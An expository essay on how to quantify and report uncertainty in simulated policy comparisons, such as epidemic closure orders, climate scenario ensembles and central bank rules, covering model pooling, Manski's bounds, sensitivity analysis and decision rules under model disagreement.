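A simulator with random shocks gives a different answer each time it runs. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024) describes the difference between two runs as noise plus the effect of the changed policy. Averaging over more runs reduces the noise. In the earlier example, the difference in deaths between paired runs had a standard deviation of about 45, so the average of 80 pairs had a standard error of 5. With 8,000 pairs it would be 0.5. As pairs are added, the average converges to what *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (2026) calls the "model-implied" average treatment effect, which may be far from the real effect.

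The spread of 45 doesn't shrink with more simulation runs, because it measures how much the benefit of a closure would vary by chance from one epidemic to the next. A ministry facing a single epidemic needs to include that variation in its interval. An interval built only from the standard error leaves it out and keeps narrowing as runs are added.

Estimating a model's parameters more precisely takes more data, not more simulation runs. In the two-week closure example, the daily growth rate of infections fell from 0.20 to −0.05 when the order began. If the analysts know the rate before the order only to within 0.01, the estimates of infections averted are uncertain too. In Model A, where the order causes the whole fall, the estimate ranges from 59,900 to 75,200, with a central figure of 67,155. In Model B, where people's own caution causes 0.15 of the 0.25 fall, it ranges from 8,700 to 11,900,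 with a central figure of 10,207. Four times as much data would make each range about half as wide.

Parameter uncertainty can also move the central estimate. If the growth rate without the order in model A is equally likely to be 0.15 or 0.25, the order averted either 37,706 infections or 118,394. The average is 78,050, well above the 67,155 that comes from putting the average rate into the model, because raising the growth rate adds more infections than lowering it by the same amount removes. Uncertainty can also lower the estimate. *Sensitivity Analysis and Optimization of Stochastic Epidemic Models under Parameter Uncertainty* (2026) finds that the number of infections each vaccination prevents first rises with the transmission rate and then falls, so averaging over uncertain rates flattens the peak. The average was about 0.8 to 1.2 infections per vaccination, less than the model gives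 when the parameters are known.

More data of the same kind would narrow the intervals of models A and B but leave the gap between them. Manski (2026) writes in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* that identification problems call for better data. Here, that could mean records from regions that closed on different dates.

Models may also fit past data similarly but make different predictions. Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023), in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, simulated an outbreak among 1,000 people with two kinds of model, one in which people who recover stay immune and one in which immunity lasts 26 weeks on average. The worst week is similar in both because it comes before immunity has had time to fade. Over a year, however, the first kind can't produce more than 1,000 infections, while the second can produce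 1,500 to 2,000. Data on the first wave would therefore do little to show which kind is right, and data on reinfections would come too late for a decision made during that wave.

Finally, the actual policy may differ from the simulated one. If the order in model A takes effect three days late, it averts 57,695 infections over the fortnight, which is below the model's interval. If it starts on time but only half the population complies, it averts 52,454. Records of past compliance help predict how many people will comply, but people may behave differently next time, and the ministry can influence their behavior through enforcement or sick pay.

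Manski (2020), in *Forming COVID-19 Policy Under Uncertainty*, criticises the influential Imperial College report of 16 March 2020 for using assumed rates of household compliance in its forecasts without justifying them. The report itself acknowledged that the impact of many measures "depends critically on how people respond to their introduction".

Published intervals usually cover simulation noise and parameter uncertainty and little else. *Modeling the potential economic benefits of an oral SARS-CoV-2 vaccine*, for example, gives an interval of about 1.7 to 3.9 million cases averted in one scenario. The paper describes this interval as accounting for "model uncertainty", but the variation comes from the inputs to a single model. Those inputs sometimes include uncertainty about implementation, and vaccine uptake was the most influential input here. The omission of other sources of uncertainty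 is a plausible reason why the typical single model's 95% intervals in the US Scenario Modeling Hub contained only about 40% of observed outcomes.

### Three displays of the same two models

Suppose the ministry receives the results of models A and B and gives them equal weight. It could present them in any of these ways:

| Display | What the reader sees |
|---|---|
| Average | 38,681 infections averted |
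| Pooled distribution | Two peaks of equal probability, one around 10,207 and one around 67,155, with almost nothing between them |
| Range with assumptions | 10,207 if people would have been just as cautious without the order, and 67,155 if they would have carried on as before |

The average lies far outside both models' intervals. It also hides the question the ministry most needs to investigate, which is what people would have done without an order.

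The pooled distribution comes from linear pooling, which averages the models' probabilities. If Fᵢ(x) is the probability that model i gives to a result of x or less, and wᵢ is the model's weight, the pool is

F(x) = Σ wᵢFᵢ(x)

Shandross, Howerton and colleagues (2026), in *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health*, explain that this treats the models as alternative predictions, each with probability wᵢ of being the true one. The variance of the pool has two parts:

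variance = Σ wᵢσᵢ² + Σ wᵢ(μᵢ − μ)²

Here μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of model i, and μ is the mean of the pool. The first sum is the uncertainty within the models, and the second is the disagreement between them. If models A and B have normal distributions with standard deviations of 3,900 and 800 respectively, disagreement makes up 99% of the pool's variance. More runs and more data of the same kind would reduce only the other 1%.

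A pool can still mislead readers if analysts publish only its 95% interval, which here runs from about 8,900 to 73,600. Most readers will assume that values near the middle of the interval are the most likely, but in this pool those values have almost no probability.

Another common method, quantile averaging, takes the mean of the models' values at each probability level. It treats the models as noisy estimates of one true distribution. For models A and B, it gives a single bell curve around 38,681 with a 95% interval of about 34,100 to 43,300, which replaces two conflicting predictions with one confident prediction that neither model supports.

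Howerton, Runge and colleagues tested the linear pool and quantile averaging on their simulated outbreak. When immunity lasted in two models and faded in two, the linear pool scored better on total cases for 84% of the simulated outcomes. For the worst week, where the models differed mainly in their transmission rates, quantile averaging did slightly better, and it scored better 71% of the time when the true rate was the average of the models' rates. The right method therefore depends on why the models differ, and it may vary by outcome even for the same set of models.

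Averages of model predictions have a good reputation partly because of arithmetic. Manski points out that, in any subject, the squared error of an average prediction can't exceed the average squared error of the individual predictions. If either model A or model B is exactly right, their average prediction of 38,681 infections has half the average squared error of the two models, but it is certain to be wrong by more than 28,000 infections.

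### When a linear pool misleads

One problem is that the records can't change the relative weights of models A and B, because both models predict identical records. If their predictions differed, evidence could shift the weights towards the model that predicted better. The two peaks have equal height only because the analyst chose the weights that way.

Pools can also be too wide. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) proves that pooling forecasts whose spread is about right gives one that is too spread out. Suppose two forecasters each report a standard deviation of 10, and their errors are independent and really are that large. The average of their forecasts has a typical error of about 7, but the pool has a standard deviation of about 12. Quantile averaging reduces this excess spread but does not eliminate it, according to *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and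 the Linear Pool* (2024).

If the individual models are overconfident, the extra width helps. The models in the Scenario Modeling Hub were overconfident, and its organisers used a trimmed pool, which drops the highest and lowest probabilities at each value before averaging. In the evaluation by Howerton and colleagues, the trimmed pool scored better than both the untrimmed pool and a version of quantile averaging. But those scores are for predicted levels, and an analyst pooling contrasts has no comparable record of whether the models' intervals are too narrow, because nobody sees what would have happened under the other policy.

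Analysts also need to calculate the difference between policies within each model before they pool results across models. Suppose one model gives 40,000 deaths with schools open and 28,000 with schools closed, and another gives 20,000 and 14,000. Closing schools saves 12,000 lives in the first model and 6,000 in the second. If the analysts pool the death counts first and then draw an open run and a closed run at random, they will sometimes compare the second model's 20,000 with the first model's 28,000 and find that closing schools causes 8,000 additional deaths, which neither model implies.

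### Why a set of models is not a random sample

The pool of models A and B gives almost no probability to the order having averted between 20,000 and 50,000 infections, but only because nobody supplied a model in between. A model in which caution caused 0.05 of the fall in the growth rate fits the records just as well as the other two, and under it the order averted 37,706 infections.

The spread among epidemic models can't be treated like a survey's margin of error, because the models aren't drawn at random from a known population of possible explanations. Modellers read the same papers, use the same data and often reuse each other's code. In Howerton and colleagues' simulated outbreak, if every model assumes lasting immunity, no method of combining them can give any probability to more than 1,000 infections. If immunity fades, close agreement among the models would make the forecast look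 more reliable without making it more accurate.

The set also depends on who takes part. The Hub issued open calls, and some of its thirteen teams took part only for certain rounds or states. Suppose that three teams submit the ministry versions of model A and one submits model B. With equal weights, the average rises from 38,681 to 52,918, although nobody has learned anything new about the epidemic.

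Climate policy has the largest example of this problem. Working Group III of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses ways to cut emissions, using scenarios from models that link the economy to the climate. For a report in 2000, the IPCC commissioned forty scenarios to cover a wide variety of futures. Some experts and governments later objected to the IPCC both creating and assessing scenarios, so it now collects whatever scenarios research teams choose to submit that pass basic checks. For its sixth assessment, teams submitted more than 2,000 global scenarios, and nearly 1,700 passed. They came from about two dozen model families, and the IPCC set no limit on the number from each.

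Nappo (2026), in *Design principles for the IPCC emission scenario ensemble*, argues that the average scenario and the interquartile range (the middle half of the scenarios) have "no probabilistic significance whatsoever". About 90% of the scenarios start from the same "middle-of-the-road" account of how societies will develop. The middle half cluster around a world population of about 9 billion in 2100, while the United Nations' median projection was nearly 11 billion. There is also a selection effect. Models that start from regional conflict or heavy fossil fuel use are less likely to produce any path to low warming, so fewer such scenarios reach the collection.

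Working Group III found that emissions peak by 2025 at the latest in every scenario it assessed that gives a better than even chance of limiting warming to 1.5 °C. Nappo accepts this finding because many teams, including some that deliberately explored delayed action, looked for a path with a later peak and none found one. That supports a claim about what these models allow, whereas the fact that most scenarios share an outcome doesn't show that the outcome is likely. The argument still fails if all the models share a mistake, for example about how fast a new technology can spread.

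Philosophers disagree about whether ensembles of physical climate models should be analysed statistically. Another IPCC working group assesses these ensembles, with stricter rules about which simulations count. Dethier defends the use of statistics in some cases, and Nappo considers that view compatible with his own. Manski is more sceptical. He notes that the historical record hasn't identified a best climate model and that teams usually choose whether to join an ensemble, so he recommends using several credible models separately. Brookings' *Why climate policy scenarios are important, how to use them* likewise advises policymakers not to force different types of model to converge, because their differences help show the nature of the uncertainty.

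If a planned set of scenarios had every model run every account of social development, analysts could see which policies appear in every scenario and which depend on the model or the starting assumptions. They still couldn't get a probability by counting scenarios.

### Incredible certitude and the trouble with wide bounds

Manski uses the term "incredible certitude" for precise predictions that rest on assumptions nobody can defend. His examples include "dueling certitudes", where analysts with different assumptions publish contradictory predictions, as the teams behind models A and B would if each reported only its own narrow interval, and "wishful extrapolation", where analysts use untenable assumptions to extend a result. He blames incentives, since scientists reward strong new findings and the public wants simple answers. In *The Lure of Incredible Certitude*, Manski (2018) considers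 the excuses for the practice and concludes that it has some appeal at most in limited contexts.

Manski bases this criticism on what he calls the law of decreasing credibility, which holds that the stronger an analyst's assumptions are, the less believable the conclusions become. The law ranks conclusions by credibility but doesn't measure how credible any particular assumption is. He admits that credibility is hard to define, and notes that the Oxford English Dictionary defines "credible" as "believable" and "believable" as "credible".

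His remedy starts with the data and no assumptions about the missing outcomes. Suppose half of a group of patients take a drug and 80% of them survive, while 60% of the others survive. If everyone had taken the drug, the survival rate would have been between 40%, if all the others had died, and 90%, if they had all lived. If nobody had taken it, the rate would have been between 30% and 80%. The drug's effect therefore lies between −40 and +60 percentage points.

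The usual objection to worst-case bounds is that nobody can use them. The statistician William Cochran, who helped propose worst-case calculations for surveys with missing answers in 1954, later decided that they gave values too large to be useful. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that worst-case bounds on effects often include zero, which often makes them uninteresting in practice, though it describes the approach as powerful when combined with further qualitative assumptions. Bounds can be very wide even with some assumptions. Manski and Francesca Molinari calculated that between 0.4% and 52.5% of people in Illinois had caught the coronavirus by 24 April 2020, a range that would tell an official little about how many people were still susceptible.

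Officials may not want ranges. *Dealing with uncertainties in environmental burden of disease assessment* observes that most policymakers are more comfortable with single, undisputed numbers, and that a long report listing every possible uncertainty won't necessarily help them.

Analysts can narrow wide bounds by combining them. In one of Manski's examples, the records of three doctors imply that the survival rate under a treatment is between 0.4 and 0.7, 0.2 and 0.6, and 0.5 and 1. If the three groups of patients would respond equally well, the rate must lie in all three ranges, so between 0.5 and 0.6. The narrower range depends on that added assumption, which is wrong if one doctor sees sicker patients.

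Layered reporting, which gives a range for each added assumption, makes this price visible. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) calls the analysis of increasingly strong assumptions the "pillar" of Manski's approach. For the closure order, in a country of ten million, it might look like this:

| Assumption added | Infections averted |
|---|---|
| Infections without the order would have been between zero and the whole population | −10,068 to 9,989,932 |
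| Only the order and people's own caution changed the growth rate, and neither raised it | 0 to 67,155 |
| Caution lowered the rate by at least 0.05, as a survey of regions without the order suggests | 0 to 37,706 |
| The order lowered the rate by at least 0.05 | 3,932 to 37,706 |
| Caution lowered the rate by exactly 0.15, as in one closely matched region without the order | 10,207 |

The critics are right that the first row is useless. But the second row needs only a fairly mild assumption to rule out the possibility that millions of infections were averted. For readers who want a single number, the last row gives one alongside the strong assumption that produces it.

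The analyst chooses the sequence of the layers, a weakness that the law of decreasing credibility doesn't address. Someone who trusts the fourth assumption but doubts the survey behind the third needs a range of 3,932 to 67,155, which the table doesn't show. When experts dispute an assumption, analysts should also give the range without it. The ends of each range are also estimates. If the growth rate before the order is known only to within 0.01, the upper end of the second row could be anywhere from 59,900 to 75,200.

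### Sensitivity analysis of the contrast

Analysts can't report every possible assumption in layers, so they need to know which inputs matter most. Sensitivity analysis measures how much a model's output depends on each input. A global analysis varies all the inputs together across their plausible ranges, because the importance of one input often depends on another. If the number of infections at the start of the closure were twice as high, the order would avert an extra 67,155 infections in model A but only an extra 10,207 in model B. An analyst who varied one input at a time around model B would therefore underestimate how much the initial number of infections can matter.

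Many analyses measure how much each input affects the level of the outcome. *A time-delayed epidemic model for control of highly pathogenic avian influenza* ranks its parameters by their influence on the basic reproduction number and on the share infected over a year. Both are levels, so the parameters may rank differently by their influence on the difference that vaccination makes.

The closure example shows how badly ranking inputs by their effect on levels can mislead. Suppose the analysts study total infections with the order in force, and vary the share of the fall that the order caused. The total stays at 10,068, so the input appears irrelevant, and the analysts might reasonably fix it at model A's value. But varying the same input changes the estimate of infections averted from zero to 67,155.

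The opposite error is to study an input that affects the totals but not the contrast. Suppose that deaths in care homes could be anywhere from 10,000 to 30,000, and that closing schools has no effect on them. Care homes may then account for most of the uncertainty in total deaths, and the ministry may pay for a study of them, even though these deaths cancel out when runs with and without school closures are compared. Analysts can avoid both errors if they rank inputs by their influence on the difference between paired runs.

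One practical reason to measure uncertainty is that it "could change the ranking and conclusions about the policy options", according to European Commission guidance quoted in *Global sensitivity analysis workflows and rankings* (2025). *Efficient Estimation of the Value of Information in Monte Carlo Models* (2013) notes that a model's output can be very sensitive to an input that never changes which decision is best. *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (2025) therefore proposes ranking inputs by the probability that learning their true value would change the choice. The starting number of infections affects the size of the closure's benefit but can't eliminate it. The share of the fall that the order caused could change the choice, because if that share is zero, the closure has costs and no benefit.

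## How should a decision-maker act when models disagree?

Whether the ministry needs to know that share depends on how harmful it considers the closure. Suppose an identical outbreak begins and the ministry must decide whether to issue the same order again. The order would avert 67,155 infections in model A and 10,207 in model B. If the ministry considers two weeks of closure as bad as 5,000 infections, the order does more good than harm in both models, and the ministry doesn't need to know why the last epidemic slowed. If it considers closure as bad as 30,000 infections, the order brings a net gain of 37,155 in model A and a net loss of 19,793 in model B. The decision then depends on which model is right, and the records can't show that.

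### When the ranking is enough

Officials need to know which action is best and seldom need to know which model is correct, according to *Vote-processing rules for combining control recommendations from multiple models*. Models that predict different epidemic sizes may still identify the same action as best.

During the 2014 Ebola outbreak in West Africa, projections differed so widely that people questioned whether models were useful. Li, Bjørnstad and colleagues (2017), in *Essential information*, rebuilt 37 published Ebola models and ran each on a population of 10,000 with 10 infectious people. Without intervention, the models projected from 184 to 9,887 cases. They then simulated five interventions, each of which changed the rate it targeted by 30%. Reducing transmission at funerals was the best option in 22 models and among the best two in 29. Reducing transmission in the community was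 best in 10 and among the best two in 33.

This agreement depends on assuming that every intervention achieves the same 30%. If community measures achieved 50% and the others 30%, community measures would be best in 32 of the 37 models. Funeral measures came first in all of the simplest models, even though those models have no separate category for funerals, so this ranking reflects how the researchers translated the measure into them. Li and colleagues acknowledge that such choices may have made the comparison less fair. They also left out costs. A follow-up, *Concurrent assessment of epidemiological and operational uncertainties for optimal outbreak control*, points out that an effective intervention may not be the best one if it is expensive or hard to carry out.

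Even when every model ranks the interventions the same way, the ranking may not be enough to choose between them if the more effective ones have larger drawbacks. In *Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty* (Shea, Borchering and colleagues, 2023), 16 teams with 17 models projected what would happen if a US county of 100,000 people reopened its workplaces in May 2020. The models mostly agreed that staying closed for six months was best for health and that reopening at once was worst, but ranking the options by days of closure gave exactly the reverse order. In the pooled results, staying closed throughout, instead of reopening when cases fell below 5% of their peak, prevented roughly 7,800 infections and required 55 more days of closure, or about 140 infections prevented per extra day. To judge whether that is worthwhile, a decision-maker needs to know the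 size of the effects, and the models differed widely on this.

Models can also seem to agree on rankings more than they do. Wade-Malone, Howerton and colleagues (2024), in *When do we need multiple infectious disease models?*, compared 2,091 versions of a simple epidemic model that differed in how fast people infect others and recover. Each version ranked vaccination, distancing measures and no intervention. No intervention came last in every version, which left only two possible rankings. In random draws of six versions, at least four agreed on the ranking 68% of the time, about as often as six coin tosses give at least four matching results (69%). The average agreement score, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.8 with the no-intervention option included and 0.19 without it.

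The same simulations suggest that a disagreement can matter little. Some versions with similar assumptions ranked vaccination and distancing differently, but they predicted nearly equal numbers of infections under the two, so choosing the wrong one would have led to few additional infections. The disagreement between Models A and B is harder to handle, because the wrong choice would lead to tens of thousands of additional infections.

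### Scenarios built around the choice

To find out whether a disagreement affects the decision, analysts have to simulate each option under each side of the dispute. Runge and colleagues call this a value of information design and consider it the most important kind of design for decision-makers. In June 2022, for example, the US Scenario Modeling Hub crossed a choice, the age limit for booster vaccines, with an uncertainty, whether a new variant would arrive.

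The same factor can be a decision at one time and an uncertainty at another. In early 2021, American health agencies were actively making choices about vaccination and distancing. By May, the agencies seemed somewhat resigned to whatever the public would do, so Runge and colleagues classify the same factors as uncertainties in that round. Of the Hub's first 17 rounds, they count six that crossed a decision with an uncertainty, three that compared only decisions and eight that varied only uncertainties. A round that varied only uncertainties can help a hospital prepare, but it can't show whether one policy works better than another.

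The choice of uncertainty matters as much as the layout. Deaths in care homes would be a useless second axis, because they cancel out of the contrast. The ministry should cross its order with the cause of the last slowdown. The table does this, with each figure giving infections over the fortnight plus 30,000 for the harm of closure if the ministry issues the order:

| | Model A is right | Model B is right | Worst case | Largest regret |
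|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue the order | 40,068 | 40,068 | 40,068 | 19,793 |
| Don't issue it | 77,223 | 20,275 | 77,223 | 37,155 |

Regret is how much worse an option turns out than the best option would have been. If the ministry issues the order and model B is right, its regret is 40,068 − 20,275 = 19,793.

### Choosing by expected value

Neither option in the table is better in both columns. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for such cases, and the most familiar is to give each model a probability and choose the option with the best average result. If p is the probability of model A, the order is worthwhile when

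p × 37,155 > (1 − p) × 19,793

which means when p is above about 0.35. The statistician Leonard Savage argued in 1954 that anyone whose choices meet certain conditions of consistency acts as if they held probabilities like these.

The ministry can decide on the order without an exact probability for model A. The main objection to using probabilities here is that they have no basis in the data, since models A and B fit the records identically. But officials who put model A anywhere between 40% and 90% can all support the order. Officials who refuse to name a probability still have to decide. If they reject the order, they act as if the probability were below 35%, and they can ask themselves whether they believe that.

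### Choosing by the worst case

Abraham Wald, who founded statistical decision theory, studied a rule that needs no probabilities. Under this rule, the ministry picks the option whose worst result is least bad. Here that is the order, whose worst result is 40,068, compared with 77,223 for the alternative.

Savage called this approach "ultrapessimistic". In the closure example, the ministry would issue the order at any cost up to 67,155 as long as model A remained possible, however strongly the evidence favored model B. The rule makes more sense when the worst case is an irreversible catastrophe, such as the collapse of the hospital system, and officials have good reason to think the model that predicts it could be right.

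The answer also depends on whether the ministry looks at outcomes under each policy or at changes from leaving the country as it is. Measured as changes, the worst result of issuing the order is a loss of 19,793, and the worst result of not issuing it is zero. Under the same rule, the ministry should then not issue the order. An analyst who reports only the difference between scenarios therefore leaves out how bad things could get under each policy, which a cautious official may care about most. Rankings by expected value or regret avoid this problem because they depend only on differences between options.

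### Choosing by regret

Savage proposed in 1951 that decision-makers minimise the largest regret instead. This rule again favours the order, whose largest regret is 19,793, against 37,155 for the alternative. With two options and two models, minimising the largest regret always leads to the same choice as expected value with equal weights. Here, both rules favour the order whenever its cost is equivalent to fewer than 38,681 infections, the average of the two models' estimates of infections averted.

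The maximum regret from each choice depends only on the smallest and largest effects the ministry considers possible. The records alone allow any figure from zero to 67,155 infections averted. The midpoint, 33,578, exceeds the order's cost, which is equivalent to 30,000 infections, so the ministry should issue the order. If it accepts the survey that cut the top of the range to 37,706, the midpoint falls to 18,853, and the ministry should not issue the order.

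A common objection to minimizing the largest regret is that adding an option nobody chooses can change the decision. Suppose the order costs 35,000. The largest regret is then 24,793 for issuing it and 32,155 for doing nothing, so the ministry issues it. An official then suggests a publicity campaign that would bring the total to 12,000 if model B is right and 80,000 if model A is right. The largest regrets become 33,068 for the order, 32,155 for doing nothing and 34,932 for the campaign. The ministry now does nothing, even though it has rejected the campaign. Defenders of the rule reply that a ministry chooses once, from the options it actually has, so its choice need not match the one it would make from a different list. That reply is fair if the list is complete, but the objection is serious if officials can add or drop options to steer the result.

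Manski (2019), in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, applies the regret rule to choices between treatments when the data don't identify their effects. In one example, judges in Utah confined 11% of young offenders and gave the other 89% sentences without confinement. Of those confined, 23% did not reoffend, compared with 41% of the others. Nobody knows how each group would have fared under the other sentence, so the share who did not reoffend could be anywhere from 3% to 92% if judges confined everyone, and from 36% to 47% if they confined nobody. The largest regret is 0.45 for confining everyone and 0.55 for confining nobody, so confinement is the better choice under the regret rule. Under Wald's rule, confining nobody is better, because its worst case is 36% rather than 3%. Confinement does well on regret mainly because the judges had tried it so seldom that the data can't rule out a very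 good result, and a government might reasonably want a stronger reason than that to lock people up.

Regret is also lower if the decision-maker can divide the population. Suppose the ministry can close schools in only some regions, the regions are separate, and costs and benefits are proportional to the number of regions with closures. Closing schools in 65% of regions cuts the largest regret from 19,793 to about 12,900. If the ministry picks those regions at random, it will also learn which model is right by comparing them with the others.

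### Searching beyond a single model

All three rules require a list of possibilities, and decision theorists disagree about how to draw one up. The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent start from one model that the decision-maker finds plausible but doesn't fully trust. They consider other models that are close to it by a chosen measure and look for the policy whose worst result across these models is best. Considering only nearby models limits the pessimism that Savage objected to.

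Manski argues that the list should instead contain every state of the world that the decision-maker considers possible, whether or not it resembles a particular model. In the closure example, if the ministry starts from model A and allows for a small error in the growth rate, the order averts at least 59,900 infections and looks safe. If it starts from model B with the same allowance, the order averts at most 11,900 and looks like a clear mistake. Each analysis appears robust because the allowance is too small to include the other model.

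Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation developed robust decision making, an approach that does not start from a preferred model. Analysts run a proposed policy through hundreds or thousands of possible futures, search the results for the conditions in which it fails, and then revise the policy to cope with them. For the closure order, they would vary the share of the earlier slowdown that the order caused. At a cost of 30,000, the order is worthwhile if it caused at least 72% of the slowdown, or equivalently, if people's own caution would have lowered the growth rate by less than about 0.07 a day. Officials can more easily ask an epidemiologist or a pollster about that figure than about whether model A is true.

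Someone still has to judge how likely the failure conditions are when no revised policy does well everywhere, as with a plain choice between issuing the order and not issuing it. This procedure is most useful when officials can change the policy itself, for example by starting with an order that lapses after a week unless the evidence supports extending it.

### Acting on noisy estimates

In the closure example, two models disagree. Central banks often face a different problem, where they have one estimate of a policy's effect but it is very imprecise. The usual practice, which economists call the plug-in rule, is to treat the estimate as exact and calculate the best policy from it.

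Montiel Olea, Plagborg-Møller and Wolf (2026), in *Optimal Policy With Noisy Sufficient Statistics*, show how badly the practice can go wrong. Suppose a central bank wants to move an outcome by 1 point, and X is the estimated effect of one unit of its policy. The plug-in rule is to apply 1/X units. If σ is the standard error of the estimate, a more cautious rule is to apply

X / (X² + σ²)

units. With σ = 0.5, the two rules give:

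| Estimated effect | Plug-in rule | Cautious rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 10.00 | 0.38 |

When the estimate is precise relative to its size, the rules recommend nearly the same intervention. When the estimated effect is close to zero, the plug-in rule recommends an enormous intervention, just when the bank knows least about what it would do. With one policy instrument and one or two targets, the plug-in rule's expected loss is infinite, because its rare, huge mistakes cause such large losses. The calculations by Caravello, McKay and Wolf discussed earlier used the plug-in approach, and Christian Wolf co-wrote both papers.

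When a bank has more than one target, the rule with the best worst-case guarantee is to do nothing, whatever the data. A rise in interest rates might move inflation closer to its target and unemployment away from its target by the same amount. If the bank can't rule this out, responding to a noisy estimate might only add error. But a bank that never acts ignores useful evidence, so Montiel Olea and colleagues recommend the cautious rule. With a single instrument, its worst-case expected loss is at most 10.4% higher than that of doing nothing, and it does much better over most of the possible effects. They also advise policymakers to prefer noisy but unbiased estimates to precise ones that may be biased, because the rule can allow for noise but not for a bias of unknown size.

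The cautious rule works only for policies that come in degrees, so a ministry could use it to set the length of a closure but not to make a yes-or-no choice. It also corrects only for sampling error. If the ministry applied the rule to model A, it would issue a slightly weaker order and still ignore model B.

Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026), in *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, address both kinds of doubt. They average over the remaining uncertainty about quantities the data inform. For quantities the data can't determine, they consider every value consistent with the evidence and choose the policy whose worst average result is best. A ministry could average over the epidemic's growth rate, which its records help measure, and take the worst case over how much of the slowdown the order caused. In simulations based on American data, their method of averaging over uncertainty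 had a lower expected loss than the plug-in rule for at least 95% of the plausible parameter values.

### What finding out is worth

The ministry may also be able to investigate before it decides. Suppose it gives the two models equal weight. If it issues the order now, the expected net gain is

0.5 × 37,155 − 0.5 × 19,793 = 8,681

If the decision-maker could first learn which model is right, it would issue the order only if model A were true, and the expected gain would be 0.5 × 37,155 = 18,578. The value of perfect information is the difference between this and the expected gain without that knowledge, about 9,900 infections. A real study is worth less because it can't identify the right model with certainty.

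At a cost of 5,000, the same information is worth nothing, since the ministry would issue the order whichever model was right. The information is worth most when the decision is most finely balanced. At a cost of 30,000, its value peaks at about 12,900 infections, when the probability of model A is 0.35. *Health and economic burden of respiratory syncytial virus (RSV) disease*, a study of how to protect young children in 72 countries from a common lung infection, also found that information was worth most at the spending levels where the best choice switched from one option to another. *Value of information analysis for pandemic response*, a study of hospital planning, found several scenarios in which further information before acting was worth nothing.

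For the Ebola models, Li and colleagues calculated that knowing the right model in advance would reduce cases by 11%. Of that reduction, 82% would come from knowing the right structure, such as whether hospitals and funerals need separate treatment. Only 12% would come from knowing whether the epidemic would be large or small, which the public debate had focused on. These figures assume that one of the 37 models is right.

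Information also takes time to collect. If the ministry postpones the order for three days while it finds out which model is right, the order averts only 57,695 infections in model A. If the harm from closure is still equivalent to 30,000 infections, the expected gain is about 13,850, which is better than the 8,681 from acting at once. If finding out takes a week, the order averts only 37,996 infections in model A and the expected gain falls to about 4,000, so the ministry should issue the order without waiting.

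### When the announcement changes the outcome

So far, the ministry's choice has affected the epidemic only through the order itself. But people also respond to what a government says it will do. Kitagawa and Martinalli compared surprise and announced interest rate paths for the Federal Reserve from the start of 2006, using only the data available then. The surprise path would have needed large surprises for several quarters in a row, so it has the problem that Leeper and Zha described. The recommended announced path was a moderate rise in rates followed by cuts. The announcement works only if people believe it, so the bank must be willing to carry it out later, even if it would then prefer something else.

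Announcing a rule for closures raises the same issue. Suppose model B is right and the ministry promises to close schools whenever weekly hospital admissions pass 500. Some people may think the government has the epidemic under control and become less careful. If their caution then lowers the growth rate by 0.05 instead of 0.15, the country has 47,775 infections in a fortnight without a closure, compared with 20,275 if the ministry had said nothing. The announcement might also have the opposite effect, by persuading people that the danger is serious. Evidence from earlier closures can't show which effect to expect if the government never announced a rule before them.

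A published scenario can change people's behaviour, as an announcement can. The Imperial College report of March 2020 projected about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain if the government took no measures and people did not change their behaviour. The government changed its policy, so nobody could test that figure. The report may also have changed the outcome directly, because it alarmed the public as well as ministers and probably made some people more cautious within days of the order to stay at home. It may therefore have caused some of the voluntary caution that complicates estimates of the lockdown's effect.

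Publishing even an honest forecast can make it wrong, because people react to it. Suppose that people become more cautious in proportion to the number of infections they are told to expect, and that a forecast of 77,223 lowers the growth rate by 0.15. If the ministry publishes that forecast, the country has only 20,275 infections. If it publishes 20,275, people are less cautious and there are about 52,800. A published forecast of about 38,300 would come true. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that such a figure exists under fairly general conditions, though finding it requires knowing how people will react. A ministry that wants fewer infections may prefer to publish a higher figure that frightens people into more caution, but the public will react less next time if it learns that the ministry exaggerates.

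A projection can be wrong for reasons other than people's reactions to it. In December 2021, the British government's scientific advisers projected a peak of 600 to 6,000 deaths a day if restrictions didn't change. They didn't change, and deaths peaked at 202 a day. According to *The need for methodological pluralism in epidemiological modelling*, the advisers relied too heavily on models of how the disease spreads and should also have looked at their own past performance and at data from other countries. Officials planning for the worst case would have weighed tighter restrictions against 6,000 deaths a day, about 30 times the actual peak.

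## How should a simulated contrast be reported to people who will act on it?

Most ministers read a summary of a projection rather than the article behind it. Someone who didn't build the model often writes that summary, and the public reads headlines based on it. The claim can get stronger at each step, as happened with a contrast about England's first lockdown.

### Where the 23,000 came from

On 16 March 2020 the UK government advised people to isolate if they had symptoms and to keep their distance from others, and on 23 March it announced a lockdown. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in its second report, published on 20 November 2025, that the lockdown should have come a week earlier. In the executive summary, it wrote that "modelling has established" that this would have reduced deaths in England up to 1 July by 48%, or about 23,000.

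The sentence prompted a letter from the Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees official statistics in Britain. Its head, Humpherson (2026), writes in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* that the 48% came from an academic article and from the evidence of Neil Ferguson, an Imperial College London epidemiologist who co-wrote the article. The Inquiry calculated the 23,000 itself by subtraction.

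Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021) modelled seven regions of England separately, with different rates for age groups and care homes, in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*. They fitted the model to deaths, hospital admissions, test results and antibody surveys, among other records. In each region, the transmission rate changes in straight-line segments that join at the dates of policy changes. Three of those dates are 16 March, 23 March and 25 March 2020, the last of which is when the lockdown took full effect.

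To simulate an earlier lockdown, the team moved the measures forward by a week and reran the model with the parameters fitted to the actual epidemic, including the severity of the disease and the size of the fall in transmission. Estimated first-wave deaths fell from 48,600 to 25,600 (95% interval 15,900 to 38,400). Locking down a week later gave an estimate of 132,800.

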